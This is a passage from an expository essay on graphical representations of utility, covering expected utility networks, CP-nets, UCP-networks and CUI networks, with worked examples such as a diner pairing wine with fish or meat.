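An event's value, v, is its share of the agent's total expected utility. Health has a share of 3/4 and wealth has a share of 2/3. Their product is 1/2, which is the share of having both, so health and wealth are independent according to v as well as p. Dividing v by p gives the theorem about expected utility. In principle, a program could calculate v and p with the same methods and then divide. La Mura and Shoham left efficient calculation for later, and Leonelli and Smith (2016), in *Directed expected utility networks*, still list the lack of fast routines as a drawback.

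These shares resemble the weights in Shoham's utility distributions, but they belong to outcomes rather than to ingredients of satisfaction, and they change with the agent's beliefs. If health becomes more likely, its share of expected utility rises even if the agent's tastes stay the same. Bayes' rule holds for v and p, and La Mura and Shoham give a modified version for u that contains probabilities as well as utilities.

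The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker had already treated utility as a ratio of this kind. *Conditional, Hierarchical, Multi-Agent Preferences* (La Mura and Shoham, 1998), which provides the foundation for the networks, draws heavily on Jeffrey's theory. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains the theory with the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The proposition's utility is the average of the utilities of swimming with and without getting cramp, weighted by how likely each is if the swim takes place. Swimming with cramp can be divided further into drowning and not drowning. Bolker's axioms require that every proposition can be divided in this way, so there are no final outcomes whose utility is independent of beliefs.

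Expected utility networks need such outcomes because their ratios compare complete outcomes without using probabilities. So although the networks share the formula v/p with Bolker and Jeffrey, they separate desires from beliefs in a way that Bolker's axioms rule out.

Bolker also proved that preferences among propositions determine less than preferences among lotteries do, and may not even fix the probabilities. In the table, suppose we keep v but replace p with the average of p and v. The four utilities become 4/3, 1, 4/5 and 1/2, and the ranking of all events stays the same, because each event's new utility is 2u/(1 + u), which increases with u. But health now has probability 5/8, wealth has 7/12, and having both has 3/8, which is more than 5/8 × 7/12, so health and wealth are no longer probabilistically independent. La Mura and Shoham avoid this in their networks by taking the agent's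 probabilities as given and using preferences over all lotteries.

Broome also describes an objection to Jeffrey's theory that concerns causes. The theory, like expected utility networks, defines the utility of an act as the expected utility if the act is true, so an act that is merely a sign of something good gets a high utility. In the earlier example of fire and smoke, if we treat "no smoke" as a choice, clearing the smoke appears to make a fire very unlikely. A modeller can avoid this by adding a separate node for the decision to clear the smoke, but must know what causes what to see that the node is needed. Broome thinks the theory works well for judging how good it would be if something were true, which is a different question from what to do.

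### Where is zero?

A more basic difficulty is that ratios depend on the zero of the utility scale, which preferences over lotteries do not fix. If we add 1 to every entry of the product version, the utilities become 2, 3, 4 and 7. Wealth now multiplies utility by 3/2 in sickness and by 7/4 in health. The attributes are no longer u-independent, so the network needs a utility link between them, although the agent would make the same choices. If we subtract 1 instead, we get back Bacchus and Grove's original table, where "neither" has utility 0 and some of the ratios are undefined.

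Setting overall expected utility to 1 does not solve the problem because, as La Mura and Shoham note, one must also fix the utility of a second event. With equally likely outcomes, giving "neither" a utility of 1/3 produces the product version, and giving it 1/2 produces the version with ratios of 3/2 and 7/4. Alternatively, they suggest expressing utilities as multiples of the reference outcome's utility, but this makes sense only once there is a zero. Probabilities don't have this problem because an impossible event always has probability zero.

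La Mura remarks that one can rescale the payoffs of any game to make them positive "without loss of generality". Rescaling leaves the players' best choices unchanged, but it can change the utility links. In one of his examples, a man orders beer or quiche while a bully watches and decides whether to fight him. La Mura lists among the game's independence assumptions that the man prefers the same order whether or not there is a fight. Suppose that avoiding the fight is worth 2 to the man, getting the order he prefers is worth 1, and the two values add. His preferences then satisfy this assumption, but no choice of zero point makes the ratios constant.

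Leonelli and Smith call La Mura and Shoham's idea of conditional utility "non-standard". The standard version compares differences, measuring how far a value moves utility from its level at a low reference value towards its level at a high one. Suppose being poor, comfortable and rich have utilities 1, 2 and 5 for a sick agent and 3, 6 and 15 for a healthy one. Being comfortable is a quarter of the way from poor to rich in both cases, since (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = (6 − 3)/(15 − 3). Adding a constant to every utility leaves these fractions unchanged because the constant cancels.

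A defender of u-independence could reply that preferences of the product form single out one zero, so the zero is not arbitrary. If we add t to every entry of the product version, the diagonal products become (6 + t)(1 + t) and (3 + t)(2 + t). They differ by 2t, so they are equal only when t = 0. We could therefore call two attributes u-independent if some zero makes their ratios constant, and this would depend only on the agent's preferences.

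For two yes/no attributes, however, this condition is very weak, because whenever the two diagonals have different sums, exactly one constant added to every utility makes their products equal. That constant may also be unusable. For the traveller who values a museum at 2, a boat trip at 1 and both at 2.5, we have to subtract 4 from every utility, which makes them all negative. With positive utilities, two things that the agent always wants can be u-independent only if having both is worth more than the sum of their separate values. This excludes partial substitutes, even though their utilities also have a product form and the agent can delegate decisions about them.

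In a larger network, one zero has to work for every independence at once. It does so when the agent's utility independences are strong enough to make utility a single product plus a constant, because removing the constant gives the right zero. With fewer independences, there may be no such zero. Suppose that living by the sea adds 1 to the agent's utility, whatever the agent's health and wealth:

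| | Inland | By the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 2 |
| Wealthy, not healthy | 2 | 3 |
| Healthy, not wealthy | 3 | 4 |
| Healthy and wealthy | 6 | 7 |

The inland column has constant ratios, but the seaside column has them only if we subtract 1 from each entry. No single choice of zero gives both columns constant ratios, so any expected utility network for this agent must link health and wealth. If the sea doubled every utility instead of adding 1, the link would be unnecessary. Yet whether the sea adds 1 or doubles every utility, the agent ranks lotteries over health and wealth the same way inland and by the sea, and the two advisers can work separately in either place.

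## Arrows as conditional preference: CP-nets and UCP-networks

Adding a constant to every utility can change the links in an expected utility network, but it never changes which of two outcomes the agent prefers. Another family of networks starts from such preferences and uses arrows. An arrow from A to B means that the value of A affects which value of B the agent prefers, all else equal.

Suppose a diner gives fish a score of 5 and meat a score of 0, and a matching wine (white with fish, red with meat) adds 2:

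| | White wine | Red wine |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 7 | 5 |
| Meat | 0 | 2 |

The diner prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat, so the preferred wine depends on the main course. But the diner prefers fish to meat whichever wine is served. The graph therefore has an arrow from main course to wine and no arrow back.

The interaction between the two attributes is symmetric. White wine is worth 2 more than red with fish and 2 less with meat, a difference of 4. Fish is worth 7 more than meat with white wine and 3 more with red, also a difference of 4. The two differences are equal in any two-by-two table, as they were for health and wealth. The arrow gets its direction from the signs, because the advantage of white wine changes sign with the dish, while the advantage of fish stays positive with either wine. These signs don't depend on the zero and unit we choose for utility, so the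 direction here is a fact about the diner's preferences.

The walker's preferences about the umbrella and the weather have the same one-way pattern. That pattern weakened the analogy with probabilistic independence, but it also makes it possible to represent conditional preferences with arrows.

### Conditional preference networks

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2013) introduced conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, first presented in 1999. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011), first published in 2004, gives a longer treatment. The researchers had in mind programs that recommend products or help customers configure them. Users of such programs often lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to state a utility function, but they can say which of two options they prefer in a given situation.

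Everyday preferences usually come with an unspoken "all else equal". Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant only that he would choose the round one if the two were similar in height, wood, price and so on.

To build a CP-net, a person goes through the attributes and names, for each one, the other attributes that can affect which of its values they prefer. These become its parents. The person then ranks the attribute's values for every combination of the parents' values. If X is the attribute, u is a combination of its parents' values, and the person ranks x above x′ given u, this means that

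(x, u, y) ≻ (x′, u, y) for every combination y of values of the remaining attributes

where ≻ stands for "is preferred to". In the language of decision analysis, X is conditionally preferentially independent of the remaining attributes given its parents. The condition concerns only outcomes that are certain, so it doesn't involve lotteries or numbers. The diner's CP-net contains just three rankings: fish over meat, white over red with fish, and red over white with meat.

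Parents play a formal role similar to their role in a Bayesian network, because once the values of an attribute's parents are fixed, the other attributes don't affect how its own values are ranked. Vassend contrasts this with his causal rule for value, in which a variable's direct effects play that role. He also points out that existing directed networks represent whatever dependences an agent happens to have.

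A missing arrow in a CP-net implies less than a missing link in Bacchus and Grove's undirected graphs. The undirected graph links health and wealth because how much the agent values one depends on the other. A CP-net has no arrow between them, because the agent always prefers health to sickness and wealth to poverty. CP-nets leave out every interaction that changes only the strength of a preference.

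### Improving flips and the priority of parents

An improving flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher. Three flips lead from the diner's worst dinner to the best:

meat with white → meat with red → fish with red → fish with white

Each flip uses one of the three rankings. If the diner's preferences are transitive, the chain puts all four dinners in the same order as their scores of 0, 2, 5 and 7, although the CP-net contains no scores.

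The middle step assumes that a good choice for the parent outweighs a good choice for the child. Fish with red is better than meat with red, even though red suits meat and not fish. This assumption is implicit in preferring fish with every wine, including one that suits meat.

The same reasoning applies to several children at once. If the preferred dessert also depends on the main course, fish with the wrong wine and the wrong dessert is still preferred to meat with the right ones.

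The priority does not extend to every combination of attributes lower down. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat to fish as a main course. This diner wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish, and wants white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. The graph is a chain from main course to soup to wine, and it ranks all eight menus except for one pair:

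- meat with vegetable soup and white wine, which has the wrong soup for the meat and the wrong wine for the soup
- fish with vegetable soup and red wine, where only the main course is wrong

The diner's statements do not determine whether one fault at the top is worse than two further down. A CP-net may therefore fit many rankings, whereas a Bayesian network determines a whole probability distribution. For health and wealth, the CP-net ranks having both first and having neither last, but does not rank health alone against wealth alone.

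*Tradeoff-enhanced* CP-nets, or TCP-nets, can settle some of these cases. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011) describes them as CP-nets with two more kinds of link. The first is an arrow from a more important attribute to a less important one, such as from health to wealth. The second is an undirected link between two attributes whose relative importance depends on other attributes, with a table giving the order of importance in each case.

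### Finding the best outcome

If a CP-net has no cycles, finding the best outcome is easy. We give each attribute without parents its preferred value, then work down the graph, giving each remaining attribute its preferred value given its parents' values.

Suppose a man prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, because a white shirt would look dull. If they differ, he prefers a white shirt, because a red one would be too flashy. Going down the graph, we choose a black jacket, black trousers and a red shirt. If only his white jacket is clean, we fix the jacket at white and choose the rest in the same way, which gives black trousers and a white shirt.

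This method always finds the best outfit with the white jacket. If we start from any other outfit with that jacket and change each remaining attribute to its preferred value, in the same order, no step makes the outfit worse, and we always end with black trousers and a white shirt. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that displays medical records. A physician's CP-net covers six items, including a CT scan, an X-ray and some notes. At first the program hides the scan and the notes and shows the X-ray divided into segments. When a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the program treats that choice as fixed and goes down the graph again. It then shows the X-ray without segments and adds a summary of the notes.

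### Comparing two outcomes

Comparing two arbitrary outcomes is much harder. In an acyclic CP-net, one outcome is certain to be better than another exactly when a sequence of improving flips leads from the worse to the better. Finding such a sequence may require a long search.

For example, suppose we want to know whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt are better than a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Starting from the second outfit, we change the jacket to black. This makes a white shirt preferable, so we can then change the shirt, which shows that the first outfit is better. If we change the trousers to black first, however, we cannot reach the first outfit, because no improving flip can make them white again. In larger networks, an attribute may have to change and change back many times. Even in a simple chain, the length of the shortest sequence of flips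 can grow with the square of the number of attributes.

For yes/no attributes with a limited number of parents each, the difficulty depends on the shape of the graph:

| Shape of the graph | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Tree (each attribute has at most one parent) | Time grows with the square of the number of attributes |
| No loops, even if we ignore the arrows' directions | Polynomial time |
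| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any graph without directed cycles | NP-hard |
| Directed cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. If no attribute has more than two parents, the bound on running time that Boutilier and colleagues cite for the second row grows with the seventh power of the number of attributes. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds a solution in polynomial time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Boutilier and colleagues left open exactly how hard the fourth case is. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder than NP-complete ones.

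The result for graphs with cycles comes from Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. They use a connection with planning, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. An improving flip is like an action because it changes one attribute and is possible only when that attribute's parents have the right values. Boutilier and colleagues had used this similarity to turn comparisons into planning problems. Goldsmith and colleagues turned planning problems into comparisons, which shows that comparing outcomes is as hard as planning.

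Many applications need only a weaker comparison. An online shop, for example, can list products in any order that doesn't contradict the customer's CP-net. For an acyclic network, a program can find such an order for two products in time proportional to the number of attributes, and can sort a list in polynomial time.

Ke et al. (2025), in *Efficient skyline query processing with user-specified conditional preference*, apply CP-nets to database skyline queries, which return the items that no other item beats on every attribute. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, study how a program might learn a person's CP-net.

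### Adding numbers

A CP-net can't say how much better one outcome is than another, so it is of limited use when outcomes are uncertain. To add this information, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013) proposed *UCP-Networks*, first presented in 2001. Utility is a sum with one term for each attribute together with its parents:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁, parents of x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ, parents of xₙ)

This is a case of generalized additive independence, since the groups of attributes may overlap. The diner's utility is a term for the main course (5 for fish, 0 for meat) plus a term for the wine given the main course (2 for a match, 0 otherwise). To compare two dinners, we add up the terms for each and compare the totals, without searching for flips.

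The graph must also be a valid CP-net for the resulting preferences. It is valid if each attribute's own term outweighs its effects on its children. Let x₁ and x₂ be two values of an attribute, where x₁ scores at least as high as x₂ in the attribute's own term. Then, whatever the values of the children and their other parents,

f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≥ the sum, over all children, of [child's term with x₂ − child's term with x₁]

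If the attribute has parents of its own, their values stay fixed. If the diner's wine is red, choosing fish instead of meat gains 5 for the main course and loses 2 for the wine. With white wine there is no loss, so the condition holds.

Now suppose fish scores only 1:

| | White wine | Red wine |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 3 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 2 |

Fish with red wine (1) is now worse than meat with red wine (2), so fish is no longer always better. The two terms still add up to the right utilities, but the graph is not a UCP-network. If the restaurant has only red wine, the method of going down the graph would give fish, although the diner would rather have meat.

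An attribute has to outweigh all its children together. Suppose fish scores 5 again, a matching wine adds 2 and a matching dessert adds 4. The 5 points for fish outweigh either match alone, but meat with its matching wine and dessert is worth 6, and fish with that same wine and dessert is worth 5.

When the lowest score for each attribute is zero for every combination of its parents' values, as it is here, we can use a quicker test. We check that the smallest difference an attribute can make to its own term is at least the sum of the largest differences its children can make to theirs. The original dinner passes, since 5 ≥ 2. A network that fails this test may still be valid, so we then have to check the full condition.

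The priority of parents also helps when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one restaurant has a 0.9 chance of serving fish and another has a 0.1 chance, and each serves meat otherwise. In the original example, the expected scores for the main course are 4.5 and 0.5. The wine can change either total by at most 2, so the first restaurant is better whatever is on the wine lists. Boutilier and colleagues suggest working down the network in this way and stopping as soon as the remaining terms are too small to change the decision.

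### Interactions without a direction

In a UCP-network, an arrow need not reverse any preference. The original health and wealth table satisfies the condition on parents and children whether the arrow runs from health to wealth or from wealth to health. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine the arrow's direction, just as probabilities alone couldn't determine it for fire and smoke.

For two interacting attributes, the preferences therefore determine the arrow only when one attribute reverses the preference for the other but not vice versa. The diner who strongly likes fish meets this condition, but many pairs of attributes don't.

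Some compact sums also have no compact UCP-network. For example, the cook's sum has three tables, one for each pair of courses. Whatever order the courses are put in, the last course appears in two of these tables, so a UCP-network has to merge those two into the full table of 1,000 numbers.

Whether arrows work for the traveller's ten evenings depends on the size of the interaction. Suppose each evening out adds 2 and each pair of consecutive evenings out subtracts 0.5. The traveller then wants to go out on any given evening whatever the other plans are, and a chain of arrows works. But if each pair subtracts 1.5, an evening out between two others changes utility by 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the traveller would rather stay in. Preferences for most neighbouring evenings then depend on each other. Nine small additive tables can still represent the utilities, but no UCP-network can do so with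 each evening as a separate attribute.

### When each choice depends on the other

The diner who gives fish a score of only 1 has the same problem. This diner prefers fish if the wine is white and meat if it is red, so the graph needs arrows in both directions. Goldsmith and colleagues use such a diner to argue that acyclic CP-nets can't capture human preferences even in some simple cases.

The diner's preferences are consistent, but the method for finding the best outcome has nowhere to start. Two dinners, fish with white wine and meat with red, are each better than any dinner that differs by one item. The CP-net doesn't determine which of the two is better, although their utilities of 3 and 2 do.

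In a large share of possible rankings, the dependencies between preferences form a cycle. There are 24 strict rankings of four dinners. In eight, neither choice affects the preference for the other; in eight, only one does; and in the remaining eight, each affects the other, forming a cycle. Goldsmith and colleagues note that with more yes/no attributes, the number of rankings that fit an acyclic CP-net is exponentially smaller than the number of all rankings. People's rankings aren't random, though, so these counts don't show how common cycles are in practice.

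Boutilier and colleagues thought cycles were uncommon. They had found it hard to invent natural examples in several domains, and their explanation was that all the attributes in a cycle must be equally important. But the diner's cycle doesn't need exact equality. It lasts as long as the scores for fish and meat differ by less than 2. Boutilier and colleagues also mention that cycles seem natural in web page layout, where the best way to show one item may depend on how the page shows its neighbours, and vice versa.

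Indifference makes the problem easier to overlook. Suppose a diner doesn't care whether the main course is fish or meat but wants the wine to match. Drawing an arrow from main course to wine and marking fish and meat as equally good leads to a contradiction. Under the ceteris paribus reading, fish with red would be as good as meat with red, and fish with white would be as good as meat with white. But the diner prefers fish with white to fish with red, and meat with red to meat with white, so fish with white would have to be better than itself. The arrow makes the wine subordinate to the main course, but the diner cares only about the combination.

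One remedy is to treat main course and wine as a single attribute with four values. Any utility function has a UCP-network if we combine enough attributes, but the tables grow with each attribute we combine, and the graph no longer shows how the combined attributes interact. The other remedy is to allow the cycle. Gimenez and Mengin show in *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization* that we can still find the best outcome in polynomial time for some cyclic CP-nets, which they call conditionally acyclic.

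Other cycles are inconsistent. Suppose Ann wants the wine to match the main course, while Ben wants a main course that contrasts with the wine. If the dinner is fish with white, Ben prefers to change the fish to meat. Ann then prefers red wine, Ben prefers to go back to fish, and Ann prefers to go back to white. These four improving flips lead back to the first dinner, so no ranking can satisfy both Ann and Ben. One person with a utility function couldn't have all these preferences, because the effect of the main course on the preference between wines would have to be opposite in sign to the effect of the wine on the preference between main courses, and in a two-by-two utility table these effects are always equal.

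Every acyclic CP-net fits at least one ranking, but Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking whether a network with cycles fits any is PSPACE-complete. Rauer et al. (2026) describe this check as especially critical when a group combines its members' preferences for a joint choice. Even when each CP-net is consistent, finding the best combined network can take exponential time under one natural measure of quality. Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025) prove in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* that a simple, fast method comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best possible result for a class that includes all tree-shaped CP-nets.

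## Arrows as an order of assessment: reference values, CUI networks and utility diagrams

An arrow in a CP-net is a claim about which value of an attribute the agent prefers. We can also use arrows when we assess utilities one attribute at a time, each conditional on the attributes before it, and add the results, where a Bayesian network would multiply conditional probabilities. An arrow from one attribute to another then means only that a person assessed the first before the second, and that the utility assigned to the second depended on the first.

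### One attribute at a time

Brafman and Engel (2010), in *Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning about Preferences*, developed this idea from definitions they had proposed a year earlier. They start by choosing a reference value for every attribute. The marginal utility of x is the utility of the outcome in which x holds and every other attribute has its reference value. Because the zero of utility is free, we can give the reference outcome a utility of zero. The conditional utility of x given y is then what x adds once y is in place:

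u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Vassend uses the same definition in his causal networks. Moving u(y) to the other side gives u(x, y) = u(y) + u(x | y), and repeating the step for more attributes gives a chain rule:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u(x₁) + u(x₂ | x₁) + u(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + u(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the health and wealth table, we can use being neither healthy nor wealthy as the reference outcome, since it has utility 0. Health alone is worth 2, and adding wealth to health is worth another 3, so having both is worth 5. If we start with wealth instead, wealth alone is worth 1 and adding health is worth another 4, which gives the same total, so we can assess the two in either order.

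Since both orders lead to the same total, u(y) + u(x | y) must equal u(x) + u(y | x). This gives an additive version of Bayes' rule:

u(x | y) = u(y | x) + u(x) − u(y)

For example, the value of health to a wealthy agent is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The probabilistic rule has the same form when written with log probabilities. La Mura and Shoham's ratios satisfied only a modified version of Bayes' rule.

The subtraction also avoids their difficulty with the zero of the utility scale, because a constant added to every utility cancels out. Vassend proves that it is essentially the only definition that does so. Suppose conditional utility is some function f of J = u(x, y) and M = u(y), and suppose that adding a constant to both utilities leaves f unchanged, while multiplying both by a positive number multiplies f by that number. Subtracting M from both gives f(J, M) = f(J − M, 0), so f depends only on the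 difference. Multiplying the difference by a positive number must then multiply f by the same number. Gains and losses could still count at different rates, but Vassend also assumes that f is differentiable at zero, which rules this out and makes f a constant times J − M. Someone who thinks that losses count for more than equal gains would reject the differentiability assumption.

### What the order costs

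A network needs fewer numbers when some earlier attributes make no difference to a later one. If we take the traveller's ten evenings in order, with staying in as the reference value, the first evening needs one number and each later evening needs two, one for each choice the night before. That makes 19 numbers, or 18 once we choose the unit, as in the undirected chain.

The sum is correct in any order, but the order can greatly change how many numbers the network needs. Suppose a person is choosing between a hotel in the city and one on the coast, and the hotel affects the value of nine possible excursions that don't otherwise interact. If the person considers the hotel first, the network needs one number for the hotel and two for each excursion, or 19 in all. If the hotel comes last, the same preferences take 521 numbers, because the person gives nine values for the excursions from the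 city hotel and then says how much moving to the coast would add with each of the 512 sets of excursions.

A bad order adds fewer unnecessary arrows here than in a Bayesian network. When the neighbours' calls came before the alarm in the order, John's call needed an arrow from Mary's, because each call was evidence of the alarm. The excursions need no arrows between them even when the hotel comes last, because the hotel stays at its reference value until then, and the excursions don't interact when the hotel is fixed.

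Fixing the order and the reference values also gives each table a definite meaning, as Fishburn's remedy did for undirected graphs. In both cases, choosing another order changes that meaning.

### Reading independence from the arrows

Brafman and Engel define independence as in probability. X is independent of Y given Z if

u(x | y, z) = u(x | z) for all values x, y and z

They show that this relation obeys the semi-graphoid axioms, four rules of probabilistic independence that Pearl and Paz used to explain why people can safely read independences from graphs.

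The first rule is symmetry. The definition, written out, is u(x, y, z) − u(y, z) = u(x, z) − u(z). Swapping u(y, z) and u(x, z) gives the condition for Y to be independent of X given Z. The second rule is that an attribute independent of a whole set is independent of every part of it. This holds because leaving attributes out of a set only means returning them to their reference values, which the definition already covers. Vassend, who allows utility functions without reference values, has to assume this rule. The other two rules concern moving attributes into or out of the condition. For example, if neither the weather nor the season affects what a museum visit adds, then the weather still makes no difference once the season is fixed.

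With these rules, standard methods for probabilities also apply to utilities. Brafman and Engel's main example is belief propagation, Pearl's method of calculating probabilities by passing messages between neighbouring nodes of a network. They show that it has the same formal guarantees when used for utilities. They also use the rules to justify both directed and undirected graphs.

### What depends on the reference values

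The chain rule and Bayes' rule hold for any reference values, although the numbers change. Suppose the reference outcome is being healthy and wealthy. Losing health first lowers utility by 4, and then losing wealth lowers it by 1. Losing wealth first lowers utility by 3, and then losing health lowers it by 2. The total is 5 in both orders, as before.

Independences that involve every attribute don't depend on the reference values either. If X, Y and Z together include all the attributes, the condition is that u is a sum of a term for X and Z and a term for Y and Z. This is Bacchus and Grove's conditional additive independence, which they defined without reference values.

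An independence that leaves out some attribute is more fragile, because it holds only when that attribute is at its reference value. Suppose someone may go on a camping trip and may buy a tent and a sleeping bag. On the trip, either item alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 3. Every other outcome, including a trip without equipment, is worth 0. If the reference outcome is staying at home with neither item, the tent and the bag are independent, because neither adds any value at home. On the trip, the bag adds 1 without the tent and 2 with it. Fixing the trip therefore makes the two items dependent, just as news of the alarm made burglary and earthquake dependent.

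The network for these preferences therefore has arrows from the tent and the bag to the trip, and no link between the tent and the bag. This is a v-structure, which conditional additive independence alone cannot produce. But if going on the trip is the reference value, the tent and the bag interact from the start and need a link. The person's preferences are the same in both cases, so the missing link reflects the modeller's choice of reference value rather than something about the person's mind.

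Sometimes the attributes suggest a natural baseline. *Anchor Levels as a New Tool* (Wakker, Jansen and Stiggelbout, 2004) studies levels of an attribute that are worth the same whatever values the other attributes take. Staying at home is an anchor level because it is worth the same with or without a tent. An anchor level is a clear starting point, but interactions may then not appear until late in the assessment. If the trip is assessed last, the tables for the tent and the bag contain only zeros, and the table for the trip contains all of the person's preferences.

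### CUI networks

Brafman and Engel's independence requires differences in utility to stay constant. The earlier *CUI Networks* (Engel and Wellman, 2008) built a directed graph on a weaker condition, conditional utility independence (CUI). CUI is the conditional form of utility independence, which requires only that preferences over lotteries stay the same. Bacchus and Grove had already suggested a graphical model based on utility independence.

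Let X, Y and Z together contain every attribute once. Y is conditionally utility independent of X given Z if, with Z held fixed, the agent's preferences over lotteries on Y don't depend on the value of X. Changing X can therefore do only two things to the utilities of Y, which are to shift them and to stretch or shrink them:

U(X, Y, Z) = f(X, Z) + g(X, Z) × U(X⁰, Y, Z), where g is positive

Here X⁰ is the reference value of X. If g is always 1, only the shift remains, and the condition becomes conditional additive independence.

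The condition can hold in one direction only. Engel and Wellman give an example with three levels of health, three levels of wealth, and a choice between living in the city and in the countryside:

| Health | City: rich, medium, poor | Country: rich, medium, poor | From city to country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fitness | 12, 6, 3 | 10, 6, 4 | multiply by 2/3, add 2 |
| Good | 8, 4, 2 | 6, 3, 1.5 | multiply by 3/4 |
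| Sick | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 0 | subtract 1 |

At each level of health, moving to the country shifts or rescales the utilities of wealth without changing the agent's preferences over lotteries on wealth. Wealth is therefore independent of location given health. But location is not independent of wealth, because at the highest level of health a rich agent prefers the city and a poor one prefers the country. The formula allows this because g must be positive but f can take any value, so one location can be better at some levels of wealth and worse at others.

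The agent always prefers more wealth and better health, but its preferences over health lotteries depend on its wealth. A rich agent in the city would choose an even chance of top fitness or sickness, worth (12 + 5)/2 = 8.5, over the certainty of good health, worth 8. A poor agent in the city is indifferent, since both options are worth 2. Engel and Wellman show that no symmetric independence holds in this example, so Bacchus and Grove's graph would link all three attributes and need all 18 numbers. With the one-way independence, we need 15 numbers, nine for the city and six for the country (f and g at each level of health). The saving grows with the number of levels, so ten levels each of health and wealth would need 120 numbers instead of 200.

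### Building a CUI network

To build the graph, a modeller asks, for each attribute x, which other attributes must be fixed so that x no longer affects the agent's preferences over lotteries on the rest. For location, the answer is health. The modeller then goes through the attributes in some order and draws an arrow to each one from every attribute in its answer, except those that are already its descendants.

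In the example, starting with location gives an arrow from health to location. The answer for health, which comes next, includes both wealth and location because no other independence is available. Only wealth becomes a parent, since location is already a descendant of health. Wealth comes last and needs no parents because both other attributes are its descendants. The graph is a chain from wealth to health to location. If wealth came second, it would need arrows from both health and location, and its table would need an entry for each of the 18 outcomes, which would remove the saving.

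These arrows can mislead someone used to CP-nets, where an attribute's parents determine how the agent ranks its values. In a CUI network, the parents of location determine how location affects everything else. Each node stores the functions f and g for its attribute, with one pair of values for every combination of the attribute and its parents. To calculate a utility, we begin with an attribute that has no children and work back towards the top of the graph, fixing each attribute at its reference value once we have used its functions:

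U = f₁ + g₁ × (f₂ + g₂ × (f₃ + …))

Both functions come from comparing outcomes. To find g, we divide the value of an improvement in the other attributes at the new level of x by its value at the reference level. At top fitness, going from poor to rich adds 10 − 4 = 6 in the country and 12 − 3 = 9 in the city, so g is 6/9 = 2/3. The function f is then what must be added to g times the reference utility, here 4 − (2/3 × 3) = 2. In the original health and wealth table, with sickness as the reference value, health has f = 2 and g = 3 because it is worth 2 by itself and triples the value of wealth. Engel and Wellman point out that g therefore describes the interaction. It is above 1 when an improvement in x makes the other attributes more valuable, and below 1 when the attributes can replace one another.

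They suggest that g will often not depend on the parents. In their own table, though, g for the country is 2/3, 3/4 or 1 depending on health, so the simplification needs checking case by case.

### Choosing procurement software

In their longer example, Engel and Wellman consider a company that wants software for running auctions among its suppliers. They describe each software package by nine features, such as bidding on bundles of goods, bidding in several stages and tracking suppliers' performance, and suggest grading each feature from one to five. A full table would have 5⁹ entries, or almost two million, one for each combination of grades.

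Splitting the utility function into a sum is of limited help because the features interact so much. For example, bidding in several stages makes decision-support tools more useful, since the company has to decide who goes on to the next stage. But multi-stage bidding can also replace bundle bidding, since the company can take bids on separate items in separate stages. Six of the features all interact with one another, so an additive graph needs a table of at least 5⁶ = 15,625 entries.

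Many of these features can still be utility independent. Three of them let suppliers make more complex bids, and all three work better if the software also has a formula for the company's total cost of dealing with each supplier. If the cost formula helps all three in a similar way, it doesn't change the trade-offs among them. Engel and Wellman also assume that the company's attitude to risk about bundle bidding doesn't depend on the other features involved. The three forms of bidding are then utility independent of the cost formula when the remaining features are fixed.

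Judgments like these lead to a network in which no feature has more than three parents, so the largest table for f or g has 5⁴ = 625 entries. Engel and Wellman shrink the tables by applying the same decomposition to them. Each resulting table covers at most three features and has at most 125 entries, but there are more tables, and their number grows exponentially if the process is repeated many times.

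Engel and Wellman made these judgments themselves, based on their knowledge of the software. The example therefore shows how much the method would save if the judgments are right, but doesn't test whether a buyer would agree with them. Engel and Wellman suggest that experts could supply the structure once and different companies could then fill in their own numbers.

They also prove that a CUI network never needs larger tables than Bacchus and Grove's graph, if the modeller decomposes the tables in this way. As part of the proof, they show that if we take any graph of conditional additive independences, put its attributes in any order, and point every link from the earlier attribute to the later one, we get a valid CUI network. The direction of the arrows in these networks reflects only the modeller's order.

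The tables are smaller, but the formula is more complicated. It multiplies the functions g together, so we can't find the expected utility by averaging each table separately, as we could with a sum. Engel and Wellman propose going through every possible outcome when there are few. They also give an algorithm for finding the best outcome, which is fast when no attribute has more than one child but can take exponential time on other graphs.

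### Attribute dominance

In 2005, Abbas and Ronald Howard introduced attribute dominance utility, a class of utility functions that needs no new version of Bayes' rule. In this class, an outcome has the lowest possible utility whenever any of its attributes is at its minimum. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) includes the class in a survey of methods.

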